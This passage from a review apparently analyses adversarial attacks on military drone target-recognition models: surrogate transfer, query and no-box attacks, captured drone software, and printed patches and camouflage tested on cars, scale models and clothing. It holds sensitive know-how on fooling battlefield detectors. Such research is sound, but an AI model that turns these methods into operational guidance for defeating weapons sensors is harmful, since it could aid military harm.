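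The 50% threshold also makes the attack look more effective than it is. A detector that reports a tank with 45% confidence has still found it, and a user who would rather check false alarms than miss a tank can set a lower threshold. Using a second kind of model may also help. The two-surrogate pattern hardly affected SAN, a model that outlines objects pixel by pixel. The overlap between its outline and the real vehicle fell only from 84% to 80%.

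*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also reports transfer to unseen detectors. Patterns made with Faster R-CNN and ViTDet cut average precision by at least 47%. The patterns also lowered detectors' confidence when the researchers projected them onto model vehicles and photographed the vehicles with a smartphone.

These rates may be so much higher than the 7% and 20% for face classifiers because camouflage can change the vehicle's whole painted surface by any amount, while Mamede and colleagues allowed only a small change to each pixel. The comparison is loose, since the tasks and measures of success also differ.

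### Computed patterns and merely strange ones

A car covered in bright blotches is an out-of-distribution input even if nobody computed the blotches. To show that the computation matters, an experiment needs a control pattern with similar colours, contrast and coverage that nobody optimised against a model. Liang and colleagues compared their pattern with ordinary paint and other computed patterns. Liu and colleagues' main comparisons were of the same kind.

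Farlow, Garratt and colleagues (2023), in *The race to robustness*, show why this omission matters. They altered up to four small circles in pictures of cars, tanks, ships and other subjects, and measured how far three image classifiers' confidence in the correct label fell. Computed circles lowered confidence by 40% on average and circles of random noise lowered it by 21%, so about half of the effect did not depend on computing the pattern. Circles computed on one classifier lowered its confidence by 46%, and they also transferred to the two unseen classifiers, lowering their confidence by 25% and 50%.

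The DAS results offer some reassurance about the camouflage experiments. DAS is also a conspicuous pattern, yet it left the detectors' scores between 80 and 89, so unusual paint alone does not blind them. But testing one weak pattern cannot replace testing a set of random ones. Such a test matters to the dispute over whether armies will bother with computed attacks, because a crew that could get half the benefit from random blotches could paint them by hand without computing a pattern.

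### Weaknesses inherited from a public backbone

An attacker may not need to guess the whole target model. The model's backbone turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, that describes what the image contains. The developer adds a smaller part, often called the head, that converts those numbers into labels or boxes. If the attacker can make the description badly wrong, almost any head will give a wrong answer.

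Inkawhich and two colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested this idea on large public models such as CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, looked for the small pixel change $\delta$ that makes the new description as unlike the original as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

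The attacker needs no labels or training data from the target and does not need to know its task. On a test of recognising cat and dog breeds, the eight CLIP models in the study labelled 86% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly. Attacks computed on one particular CLIP model reduced the other models' accuracy to 16% on average. Using two surrogates reduced it to 8%, and adding DINOv2, a public model trained on pictures alone, reduced it to 4%. The choice of surrogate mattered a good deal, since using a different CLIP model alone left accuracy at 58%. Random noise of the same strength, the kind of control that the camouflage tests lack, had very little effect.

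Attacked images also tended to look unlike the models' training data. Inkawhich and colleagues added a filter that rejects such out-of-distribution inputs, set to accept 95% of ordinary images. It rejected 96% of the images attacked with the two-surrogate method. The researchers point out that rejecting an image can mean missing a target without anyone noticing. Drone software that discards unfamiliar images would miss a tank in one of them, so a developer would do better to send such images to an analyst.

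The Air Force experiment assumed that the developer uses the backbone unchanged. A military developer would more likely fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on pictures of military equipment. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) examined how fine-tuning affects attacks, using 352 image classifiers built from 21 public backbones. When the developer had trained only the last layers, attacks from a surrogate with the same backbone worked nearly as well as white-box attacks. Retraining all the parameters substantially weakened these attacks. Attacks computed on the backbone alone, by a method much like the Air Force one, remained effective in both cases.

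Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beat a strong query-based method, but they allowed that method only ten queries per image, which made it easy to beat. Their more useful finding is that having the public backbone's parameters helped the attacker at least as much, on average, as knowing everything about how the developer had trained the model but lacking the parameters.

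Whether an attack transfers between detectors also depends on the backbone. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked 11 models that developers had fine-tuned on the same driving scenes, making small changes to every pixel. An attack on a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the average precision of a different type of detector with the same backbone from 28.7 to 2.2. The same attack cut the precision of a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0, so having the same backbone mattered more than being the same type of detector. All 11 models shared fine-tuning data, though, whereas an attacker would not have an enemy's battlefield pictures.

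Some public backbones are more exposed than others. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested attacks on classifiers of computer-generated images. The attacks succeeded about 56% of the time when transferred between Swin and CLIP backbones, but only 8% to 10% when the target used DINOv2. A developer may therefore gain some protection by picking a backbone that resists attacks built on the popular ones, at least until attackers add it to their surrogates. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) notes that developers who use a public backbone can't control how its makers trained it, but can harden the model during fine-tuning.

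### From public models to fielded drones

The public evidence that fielded drones contain such components is suggestive but not firm. The Kyiv Independent's report on open-source products such as YOLOv8 describes Ukraine's industry as a whole and doesn't specify which version a particular drone carries. "Open-source" may also mean only that the developer used YOLOv8's published code and trained the parameters from scratch, in which case an attacker would have the design but not the backbone's parameters. An army can settle the question by recovering a drone's software, as Ukrainian investigators did with a Russian one, but only for one weapon at a time.

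A surrogate that lacks the military model's classes can still help an attacker who only wants to suppress detection. COCO has no label for a tank, but the attacker can reduce the surrogate's confidence in every box on the vehicle, whatever the label, as Liu and colleagues did. Making the target model report a particular wrong object is harder. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, did this between models with no classes in common by finding the surrogate class that corresponded most closely to the one they wanted the target model to report. An enemy would need some idea of the target model's labels to do the same.

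The larger gap is in the data. The backbone experiments used images of subjects such as pets, flowers and street scenes, and the camouflage experiments used civilian vehicles. Ukraine's Avengers has enough training data for its developers to retrain every parameter of a public model, and Arakelyan and colleagues found that full retraining weakened surrogate attacks most. Those attacks also worked less well on the study's two specialised datasets, pets and flowers, which hints that a model trained for a narrow subject may be harder to attack. Neither result came from a military detector, and the backbone experiments edited pixels directly, so they don't show whether a painted pattern could exploit an inherited weakness after full retraining.

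An average success rate is also of limited use to the crew of a single truck. Arakelyan and colleagues cite Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular attack would transfer to an unseen model. A commander could accept that uncertainty if the pattern were free and did no harm when it failed, but bright blotches make a truck easier for people to spot.

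## Computer experiments on attacker access: queries, feedback and captured copies

An attacker who can test patterns on the target model can see whether they work, instead of guessing from tests on another model. Published attacks of this kind need from one query to more than 100,000. An army cannot send test images to an enemy drone, so it must either learn from the results of combat, which is slow and brings losses, or capture one of the drones.

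### Attacks that learn from the target's answers

An attacker without the model's parameters can still search for an error by trial and error, or estimate the gradient from the model's answers.

Trial and error works well when the attacker can see the model's score for every label. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tested a method that first adds faint vertical stripes in random colours to a photograph. It then shifts the colour of one randomly placed square at a time and keeps each change that brings the model closer to a mistake. The test used three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs, and capped the change to each pixel at 0.05. The median number of queries per photograph was 24 for one classifier, 11 for another and 1 for VGG-16, which means that the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the photographs.

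A model that returns only a label gives the attacker much less to work with. The usual method starts with the original image and another that the model already gets wrong, and looks for the point between them where the label flips. Each query halves the remaining gap, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth. At that point the attacker tries $n$ small random changes $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and records $s_i = +1$ if the model gets the changed image wrong and $s_i = -1$ if it gets it right. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the standard estimate of the gradient, which in this notation is

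$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i u_i$$

Adding the changes that caused an error and subtracting the others gives a direction that tends to cause errors. This estimate improves slowly with more answers. For the earlier 10,000-pixel image, its cosine with the true gradient is typically about 0.08 after 100 answers and 0.24 after 1,000. Even 0.08 is roughly eight times what a random direction would typically give, and the attacker can take a step in the estimated direction and repeat.

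*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured how many queries several label-only attacks need on an ImageNet classifier. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) did the same for PatchBandit, which searches for the position, colours and size of a patch that will hide an object from a detector. The studies set different limits on the attacker, so their query counts are only roughly comparable.

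| Attack | What the target reveals | Median queries per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Score for every label | 1 to 24 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| RayS | Label only | 328 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | 1,752 to 3,591 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| OPT | Label only | 9,731 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| PatchBandit | Confidence in each detected object | 177 to 1,079 | MohajerAnsari and colleagues |

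Earlier attacks needed far more queries. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) reported that the label-only attacks of its time needed between 71,000 and 261,000 queries per ImageNet photograph.

PatchBandit is the closest of these to a battlefield attack. It hid the main object from the detector YOLOv5 in 77.5% of photographs, and from YOLOS, a transformer detector, in 59.1%. But it computed a separate patch for each photograph, and a crew hiding a truck needs one pattern that works from many angles. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used about 110,000 queries to search for a single reusable patch.

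### What a query would cost in war

Counting queries understates the problem, because some cost the attacker much more than others. Debenedetti and colleagues consider systems that look for forbidden material, such as a website's filter for explicit images. They call a query "flagged" if the model recognises what the attacker is trying to hide, and write the cost of an attack as

$$Q_{\text{total}} \, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

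where $c_0$ is the small basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. Between 50% and 84% of the queries in the attacks they measured were flagged. Salmani and colleagues estimate that someone running such an attack through posts on X would lose the account after about 20 posts.

On a battlefield, a flagged query is a vehicle that the drone has recognised. RayS made the fewest queries of the label-only attacks, but 244 of its 328 were flagged. A stealthier version by Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, which would still leave about 100. If an army copied the procedure with real trucks, the enemy would recognise about 100 of them before the army fooled the model on one image. Eykholt and colleagues write that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

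The army could not copy the procedure faithfully in any case. A drone reports to its operator, if it reports to anyone, so the people under it see only whether it attacks and whether it hits, not scores or labels. Query attacks also depend on comparing images that are almost the same. *Blacklight* (2020), a study of how to defend against such attacks, notes that nearly all of the queries are small variations on one original. Two drone attacks never produce such a pair, because the angle, light and background all change between them.

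### Attacks built from a handful of images

The transfer experiments described earlier relied on surrogates trained on large datasets. Some researchers have studied a case that is harder for the attacker, which they call "no-box". *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as one where the attacker has neither the target's outputs nor its training data, only some images that the target probably labels correctly.

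In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) showed that 20 images can be enough to build an attack that works on other classifiers. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images mostly memorises them, so attacks built on it often fail against other classifiers. They instead trained a network to redraw every image as one of a few reference pictures of the same class, which forced it to learn what distinguishes one class from the other. They then changed each image so that the network tended to redraw it as the wrong class, and tested the changed images on eight ImageNet classifiers.

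The classifiers labelled only 31% of these images correctly on average. Attacks built on a classifier trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet pictures were slightly less effective, leaving accuracy at 36%. Attacks of the same strength built on an ordinary classifier trained on 20 images left accuracy at 81%, so the size of the changes alone does not explain the drop to 31%. With 10 photographs of faces, the method also reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system from 100% to 15%.

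These results are less alarming for armies than they look. Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, about three times the common cap, and reducing the limit to 0.08 more than doubled the commercial system's accuracy, to 34%. They also trained a new surrogate for each attack, using the image they were about to alter, whereas a truck crew does not know which image the drone's camera will take. The experiment shows that an attacker editing image files does not need a large dataset, but it did not test a pattern that has to work from unforeseen viewpoints.

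A real army would usually have more than 20 images to work with. It can download public backbones, and it has its own drone footage of vehicles and terrain similar to those in the enemy's training data. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks by what the attacker knows and can query. Among the attacks that need no queries, they found none designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, and they called this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario". Research on no-query attacks has therefore focused on attackers who are better or worse informed than an army is likely to be.

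### Learning from hits and misses

Soldiers do get some feedback, since they can see whether a drone hits a vehicle. Suppose that drones hit 80% of the ordinary trucks they attack, and that a new pattern would cut this to 60%. The army wants to know whether the pattern works or its crews have just been lucky. It might set the usual standards of 5% significance, meaning that a useless pattern has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference, and 80% power, meaning that a pattern this good has an 80% chance of passing the test. With hit rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of attacks it must observe in each group is approximately

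$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.40}{0.04} \approx 78$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. The army therefore needs about 80 comparable attacks on trucks with the pattern and another 80 on trucks without it. At these hit rates, drones would hit about 112 of the 160 trucks.

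The number of attacks needed depends heavily on how well the pattern works. If it cut the hit rate to 20%, about ten attacks in each group would be enough, so an army would probably notice such a large effect quickly. If it cut the rate only to 70%, the army would need nearly 300 in each group. That would make it very hard to improve a pattern step by step, as a query attack does, because most steps bring only a small gain.

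Testing many patterns also makes false positives more likely. If an army tests ten useless patterns, each against its own comparison group, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will appear to help. Tightening the significance level to 0.5% would largely prevent this, but the army would then need more than 130 attacks per group instead of about 80.

All these figures assume that the attacks are comparable and that the army learns the result of every one. In practice several things would blur the signal:

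- Human pilots steer many drones all the way to the target. If the pattern affects only half of the drones that attack, a real drop from 80% to 60% among those drones becomes a drop from 80% to 70% overall, and the army needs nearly 300 attacks per group again. Crews often can't tell which kind of drone attacked them.
- If a bright pattern also helps pilots find the truck, it could confuse the software and still save no trucks.
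- Destroyed crews don't file reports. If units report every miss but only half of the hits, a true hit rate of 80% looks like 67%. A useless pattern will seem to work if the army collects reports this way for painted trucks but has complete loss records for the others.
- Rain, smoke and jamming all make drones miss. If the new paint arrives in a foggy month, it may get the credit for the fog.
- Attacks on the same day share weather, pilots and software, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated attacks. With five attacks per day and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the standard correction multiplies the requirement by $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$, which turns 80 attacks into 144.

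An army could reduce some of these errors by choosing at random which trucks in each unit get the pattern. It could also film the attacks, since an observer can learn more from seeing a drone swerve away from a truck in the last seconds than from a record of a miss. It would still have to finish the trial before the enemy changed the software.

### What a captured copy provides

A working copy of the enemy's model removes most of this statistical problem. A model normally gives the same answer to the same image, so one test can replace dozens of engagements. The army can compare thousands of simulated patterns without risking a truck, and if it can read the model's parameters, it can also compute the gradient directly. It may also learn which objects the model recognises and how confident the model must be before the drone attacks.

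An attacker with a captured copy of the model could also use it to find out which nets, ordinary paints or arrangements of branches hide a vehicle best. Capture makes computed patterns easier to produce, but it also helps the attacker improve the cheap alternatives.

Encryption can keep a model's parameters secret without preventing queries. Suya and colleagues describe an encrypted model running on the attacker's own hardware, which the attacker can query as often as they like. Debenedetti and colleagues say that label-only attacks also apply to hardware-protected models in an attacker's possession, such as those in phones and self-driving systems. High query counts matter much less here. If a captured drone's computer handled ten images a second, 110,000 queries would take about three hours. If the protection also stops the computer from running outside the drone, the attacker has to use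 surrogates again.

An attacker with unlimited queries can also use the answers to train a copy of the target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Researchers judge these copies partly by fidelity, the share of images on which the copy and the original agree, and partly by how often attacks developed on the copy also fool the original. The experiments differ so much in their assumptions that Oliynyk and colleagues could compare only a small fraction of them, which makes it hard to predict how good a copy an army would get.

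The defender can also make a captured copy less useful by using several models. If a fleet uses four models in equal numbers, and a pattern cuts hits from 80% to 60% against the captured model but has no effect on the others, the average hit rate falls only to 75%. The pattern might transfer to the other models, though, and an enemy who captures all four can design against them together. Updates also make an old copy less useful, but perhaps not useless, because developers often build a new version by continuing to train the old one. The captured model is therefore probably a much better surrogate for the new version than anything in a public library.

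### What is known about captured drones

The best-documented case is the Russian drone mentioned earlier, whose unencrypted software Ukrainian investigators could read. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, identifies it as a Molniya that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The experts who examined its Nvidia computer could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and said its code showed what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise. The drone had a camera but no antenna for contacting an operator. Other AI-equipped drones in the attacks failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Officials showed reporters two of them with their Nvidia modules.

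Meduza does not say whether the experts also recovered the model's parameters. A drone with no radio link has to carry its model on board, so the parameters would probably be readable on an unencrypted computer if its storage survived. The article also does not mention anyone using the software to design camouflage.

Captured hardware of this kind is fairly common. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) searched the public database in which Ukraine's military intelligence service lists foreign parts from Russian weapons. In November 2026 the database had nine records of Nvidia components, from weapons including Lancet and V2U attack drones, Geran-2 long-range drones and the S-71M cruise missile. A record shows that investigators recovered a chip, but not that the chip still worked or that they could read its software.

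### How realistic white-box access is

Capture makes white-box attacks more realistic, but mainly against drones that recognise targets on board. An army that flies many of these drones into enemy territory should expect to lose some intact, so a developer would be wise to assume that the enemy will eventually have the model.

That assumption is too pessimistic if applied to every enemy at all times. The first attacks with a new model come before anyone has captured it, and a copy captured later may be burnt, encrypted or out of date. The troops who need protection may also be far from the specialists who could use a captured copy. Capturing a drone reveals even less about a model that runs on a server. NGA Maven and Avengers analyse footage that drones and satellites have sent back, so a downed reconnaissance drone may contain no recognition model.

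## Outdoor trials of printed patches and vehicle camouflage

An army with a captured copy of an enemy's model can compute a pattern that fools it in digital images. To use the pattern in the field, the army must print it and fix it to a vehicle, and the enemy's camera must capture enough of it. Published trials with full-size vehicles are rare. The American think tank RAND conducted flights over a Jeep, and the most detailed of the other trials used three cars. Most other tests used scale models or simulated scenes.

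### What printing and distance remove

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can, so patch designers usually penalise colours outside a standard list of printable ones. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, instead measured their own printer by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than those requested.

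Limiting patches to printable colours had less effect than one might expect in tests on simulated aerial pictures. The patches compared were computed under identical settings except for the permitted colours. The printable ones worked better against three of six models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel, and worse against two of four detectors.

Space on the vehicle is another limit. A truck's cab and cargo bed have a gap between them, so one flat sheet can't cover both. Shrestha and colleagues used a square panel 2 m wide, which they designed as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells. The number of cells that fall within the width of one camera pixel is

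$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s} = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2} \approx 7.2$$

where $R$ is the number of cells along one side, $s$ is the width of the panel in metres, and $g$ is the width of ground that one pixel covers, here 5.6 cm. The whole panel spans only 2 / 0.056 ≈ 36 pixels. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light stripe and one dark stripe, so any pattern that repeats more often than about every 11 cm blurs into a single colour. The attacker designs about 65,000 cells, and the camera records about 1,300 pixels.

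The value of $g$ depends on the lens as well as the distance. With the wide-angle camera in this simulation, 5.6 cm per pixel corresponds to a height of about 40 m. The panel would span 71 pixels from 20 m and 24 from 60 m. A lens with ten times the focal length would give the same picture of the panel from 400 m as the wide-angle lens gives from 40 m. A reconnaissance drone with a good zoom could therefore record more of the pattern's detail than a cheap attack drone much closer.

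Viewing angle also makes a large difference. If the drone stays at a height of 40 m but moves sideways until it sees the truck from 60° off the vertical, the truck is twice as far away and the angle makes its roof look half as deep. The panel then covers about 18 by 9 pixels, an eighth of its former area.

The simulated attacks weakened roughly as expected from this geometry. Against SegFormer-B0, one of the outlining models, a printable patch seen from nearly overhead succeeded 69% of the time at 19 to 30 m, 18% at 30 to 40 m and 4% above 50 m. Across all heights, success fell from 29% within 10° of the vertical to zero beyond 60°, so a roof patch is a poor defence against a drone that flies in low from the side. Time of day mattered less, with success between 11% and 17%. These figures come from only three test vehicles, but success fell so steeply with height that the general trend is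 probably right.

The crew also needs one pattern that works in every picture. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 overhead images, and every patch made SegFormer-B0 fail on its own image. A single printable patch computed for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42% of the same images. This shared patch removed 25% of the vehicle pixels beneath it from the model's outline, but only 3% of those elsewhere, so it mostly hid what it covered. A picture of a small patch erasing a whole truck may therefore show a pattern computed for that one picture.

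### Cars filmed from above

Military interest in aerial patches predates the outdoor trials. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, a Dutch-led team that included defence ministry staff, published *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* in 2020. They wanted to protect aircraft, which are too large to cover quickly with nets. They reasoned that if analysts look only at objects that software has flagged, a plane only needs to be hidden from the software. They pasted computed patches onto satellite and aerial images of planes and greatly reduced detections by YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector. They did not print a patch, but they expected a printed one to have a similar effect.

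Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patches outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. The team, from two Australian universities, retrained YOLOv3 to find cars in overhead images and attacked it with full knowledge of its parameters. They laid a printed sheet of paper measuring 1.19 by 0.84 m on the roofs of real cars, and filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 m up and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They also laid three printed strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, on the ground around a car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle.

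The table shows the detector's average confidence that each car is present when it has the pattern, as a share of its confidence without the pattern. The ranges cover tests in sun and shade and, in the side street, with a moving car.

| Scene | Pattern | Car | Confidence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Roof patch | Grey | 25% to 34% |
| Side street, 40 m | Roof patch | White | 20% to 29% |
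| Side street, 40 m | Strips around the car | Grey | 43% |
| Side street, 40 m | Strips around the car | White | 75% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof patch | Blue, in shade | 21% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof patch | Grey, in sun | 51% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof patch | White, in sun | 75% |

These are large effects on real cars, and they are the best evidence here that a pattern designed on a computer can still work when it is printed and viewed by a real sensor. Whether they would hide a car depends on the detection threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and 34% of that confidence remains, it would score 0.31, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. If 75% remains, it would score 0.67, and the detector would still report it.

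The attackers also had unusually favourable conditions. They knew the model completely, and they computed each patch on hundreds of pictures taken at the site where they later tested it. An army defending a fixed airfield or depot could take such pictures, but a moving truck passes through many backgrounds. The comparison between cars in the car park is also unclear, because the blue car was in shade and the other two were in sun.

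Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, revisited the same patch designs and found that the position that worked best in digital tests did not work best outdoors. In the digital tests, strips around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch did better on both cars for which there is a comparison. However, the outdoor results come from the earlier trial by Du and colleagues. Woo and Lee's table cites that paper and has the same 11 results and frame counts.

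Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lose more of their effect outdoors because they work by changing the car's surroundings. A small placement error, a shadow or a change of viewpoint alters how the strips line up with the car, while a roof patch stays fixed to it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it directly, and the outdoor comparison used two parked cars in sunlight.

### How much an ordinary pattern achieves

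Outdoors, Du and colleagues filmed cars with a computed patch and cars with nothing on the roof, but none with a printed random pattern of the same size as a control. Some of the loss in confidence could therefore come from covering part of the roof with something colourful.

Digital tests give some idea of how much of a patch's effect a random pattern can produce by itself. The table gives average precision, so a lower score means the detector does worse. Adhikari and colleagues counted whatever the detector found in the original pictures as correct, so its score without a patch is 100 by definition. The last column gives the random pattern's share of the total fall in score.

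| Pattern | No pattern | Random pattern | Computed pattern | Random share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on a plane (Adhikari and colleagues) | 100 | 52.3 | 5.6 | 51% |
| Small patch on a plane (Adhikari and colleagues) | 100 | 94.0 | 37.8 | 10% |
| Patch on a car roof (Woo and Lee) | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 72% |
| Strips around a car (Woo and Lee) | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 | 59% |

The large plane patch was a fifth of the width and height of the box around the plane, and the small one was a tenth. Random noise did much more harm at the larger size, probably because it hid more of the plane. Computing the pattern mattered more when the patch was small.

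Woo and Lee attribute the loss in performance mainly to the computed patterns. For the roof patch and the strips, however, random patterns account for well over half of the drop in precision. The confidence scores do support the claim, since a random roof patch reduced confidence by 29% and a computed one by 73%.

Shrestha and colleagues went furthest with this kind of control. For every attack, they also tested an ordinary, uncomputed design of the same size in the same place and subtracted its success rate from the attack's. They counted a success only when a detector that had found a vehicle with at least 50% confidence no longer did so. Across the four detectors, computed patches succeeded 2.9% to 6.8% of the time, and the ordinary design 1.1% to 4.9%. The largest difference on a single detector was 2.6 percentage points. The ordinary design's success rate was 59% to 92% of the computed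 patch's for three of the detectors, and a little over a third for Faster R-CNN.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent success of patches against aerial detectors comes from putting any object on the roof. The warning is sound, and the tests on planes and cars support it, but the exact shares shouldn't be applied to other attacks. Their patches barely worked against detectors, so the shares are ratios of two small numbers. Against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the printable patch succeeded 12.7% of the time and the ordinary design only 0.1%, so nearly all of the effect came from the computed pattern.

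A low success rate can also result from problems in the attacker's software. One of their patches, aimed at an outlining model with a Swin-T backbone, at first succeeded only 0.5% of the time, about as often as the control. They found that the optimisation had failed to converge, and changing the method raised the success rate to 5.9%. A better optimiser might also find stronger patches against the detectors.

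### A null result on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues then printed their patch and tested it on two die-cast model vehicles. A scale model can stand in for a real vehicle because a model one-twentieth as long, photographed from one-twentieth of the distance, fills the same number of pixels. They photographed the models from above, indoors and on a driveway, with and without the patch. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights covered by the simulation. RetinaNet, the only detector they had used to compute the patch, found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

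No successes in 21 attempts does not mean that the true success rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of 21 failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

Shrestha and colleagues report a simulated success rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead, just below the bound. A printed patch with that success rate would still fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time. The experiment therefore detected no transfer from simulation to print, but it also did not show that printing weakened the attack.

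The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and the patch is likely to succeed or fail in all the pictures from the same position. If each position counts as one attempt, the upper bound rises to about 35%. RetinaNet was also a poor choice for testing whether printing weakened the patch. The patch beat it only about 5% of the time across all the simulated views, so even if printing had no effect, there would be about a one-in-three chance of 21 failures in a row.

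The physical result does not cover the models that the patch fooled best in simulation. The researchers tried to test an outlining model, but it outlined the unpatched vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 pictures. In the physical test, the patch succeeded once against the detector, lowering its confidence from 0.57 to 0.36. The researchers left this success out of the bound because it came from the closest camera position, which was below the range of heights in the simulation.

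A die-cast model also differs from a truck in its materials and finish, and nothing in the test moved. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing the bound as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors.

### Patterns that look like ordinary camouflage

Most computed patches are bright and strange, so people notice them easily. Several groups have tried to build the attack into patterns closer to standard camouflage, which would remove one of the sceptics' objections if it worked in the field.

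*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, starts from a fixed set of camouflage colours. A computer scatters 256 points, called seeds, over the cloth and gives each a colour. Every spot takes the colour of its nearest seed, which produces angular blotches like those on some military uniforms. The computer then moves the seeds but cannot change the colours.

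A sharp border between blotches would give the computer no gradient to follow, so the method blends them very slightly. The colour at a spot $p$ is

$$f(p) = \sum_i w_i(p)\, c_i, \qquad w_i(p) = \frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of seed $i$ and $d_i(p)$ is its distance from the spot. With $\tau$ set to 0.001, the nearest seed has nearly all the weight, but the computer can still calculate how moving a seed would change the detector's output.

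The researchers put these patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people and compared them with random blotches in the same colours. Random blotches are a much better control than ordinary clothing, because they differ from the computed patterns only in where the blotches are. The average precision of YOLOv10 was between 59 and 70 with random blotches and between 26 and 29 with computed patterns. The computed patterns also worked against YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12, though these are similar models trained on the same public pictures. When the researchers pasted a patch onto people in real photographs, average precision fell only from 45 to between 39 and 42.

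The pattern's main weakness is its sensitivity to colour. Recolouring a finished pattern with a different set of camouflage colours removed nearly all of its advantage over random blotches, and lightening just one dark green until it was nearly lime raised the detector's score by about 17 points. Measuring the dyes in advance, as Shrestha and colleagues did with their printer, could correct for printing errors, but mud, fading and evening light would still change the colours in use. The researchers have not yet tested a printed version.

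Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, made clothes. They produced the patterns with an image generator, adding penalties for straying from standard military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. They also varied the apparent size of the person during training. In digital tests, this raised the attack's success rate from 59% to 93% against the detector they had used to make the pattern. The same pattern succeeded 66% of the time against YOLOv8 and 40% against YOLOv3, neither of which they had used to make it.

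They then printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed one person outdoors from a drone. They report that it still worked as the person's pose, the viewing angle and the distance changed. But they don't give the drone's height or any results for the same person in ordinary clothes. They counted every frame without a detection as a success, so the count may include frames in which the detector would have missed the person anyway. Their simulated camera looked from only 2° to 18° above the horizontal, which resembles a low approach more than surveillance from overhead.

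*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and others, offers two versions of vehicle camouflage. One copies the ground immediately around the vehicle, so a crew would have to repaint after moving. The other copies features common to the whole type of scene, which should suit a moving vehicle better. The study edits real photographs because driving simulators offer few vehicle shapes and settings, and a pattern computed in a simulator may exploit that simulator's quirks.

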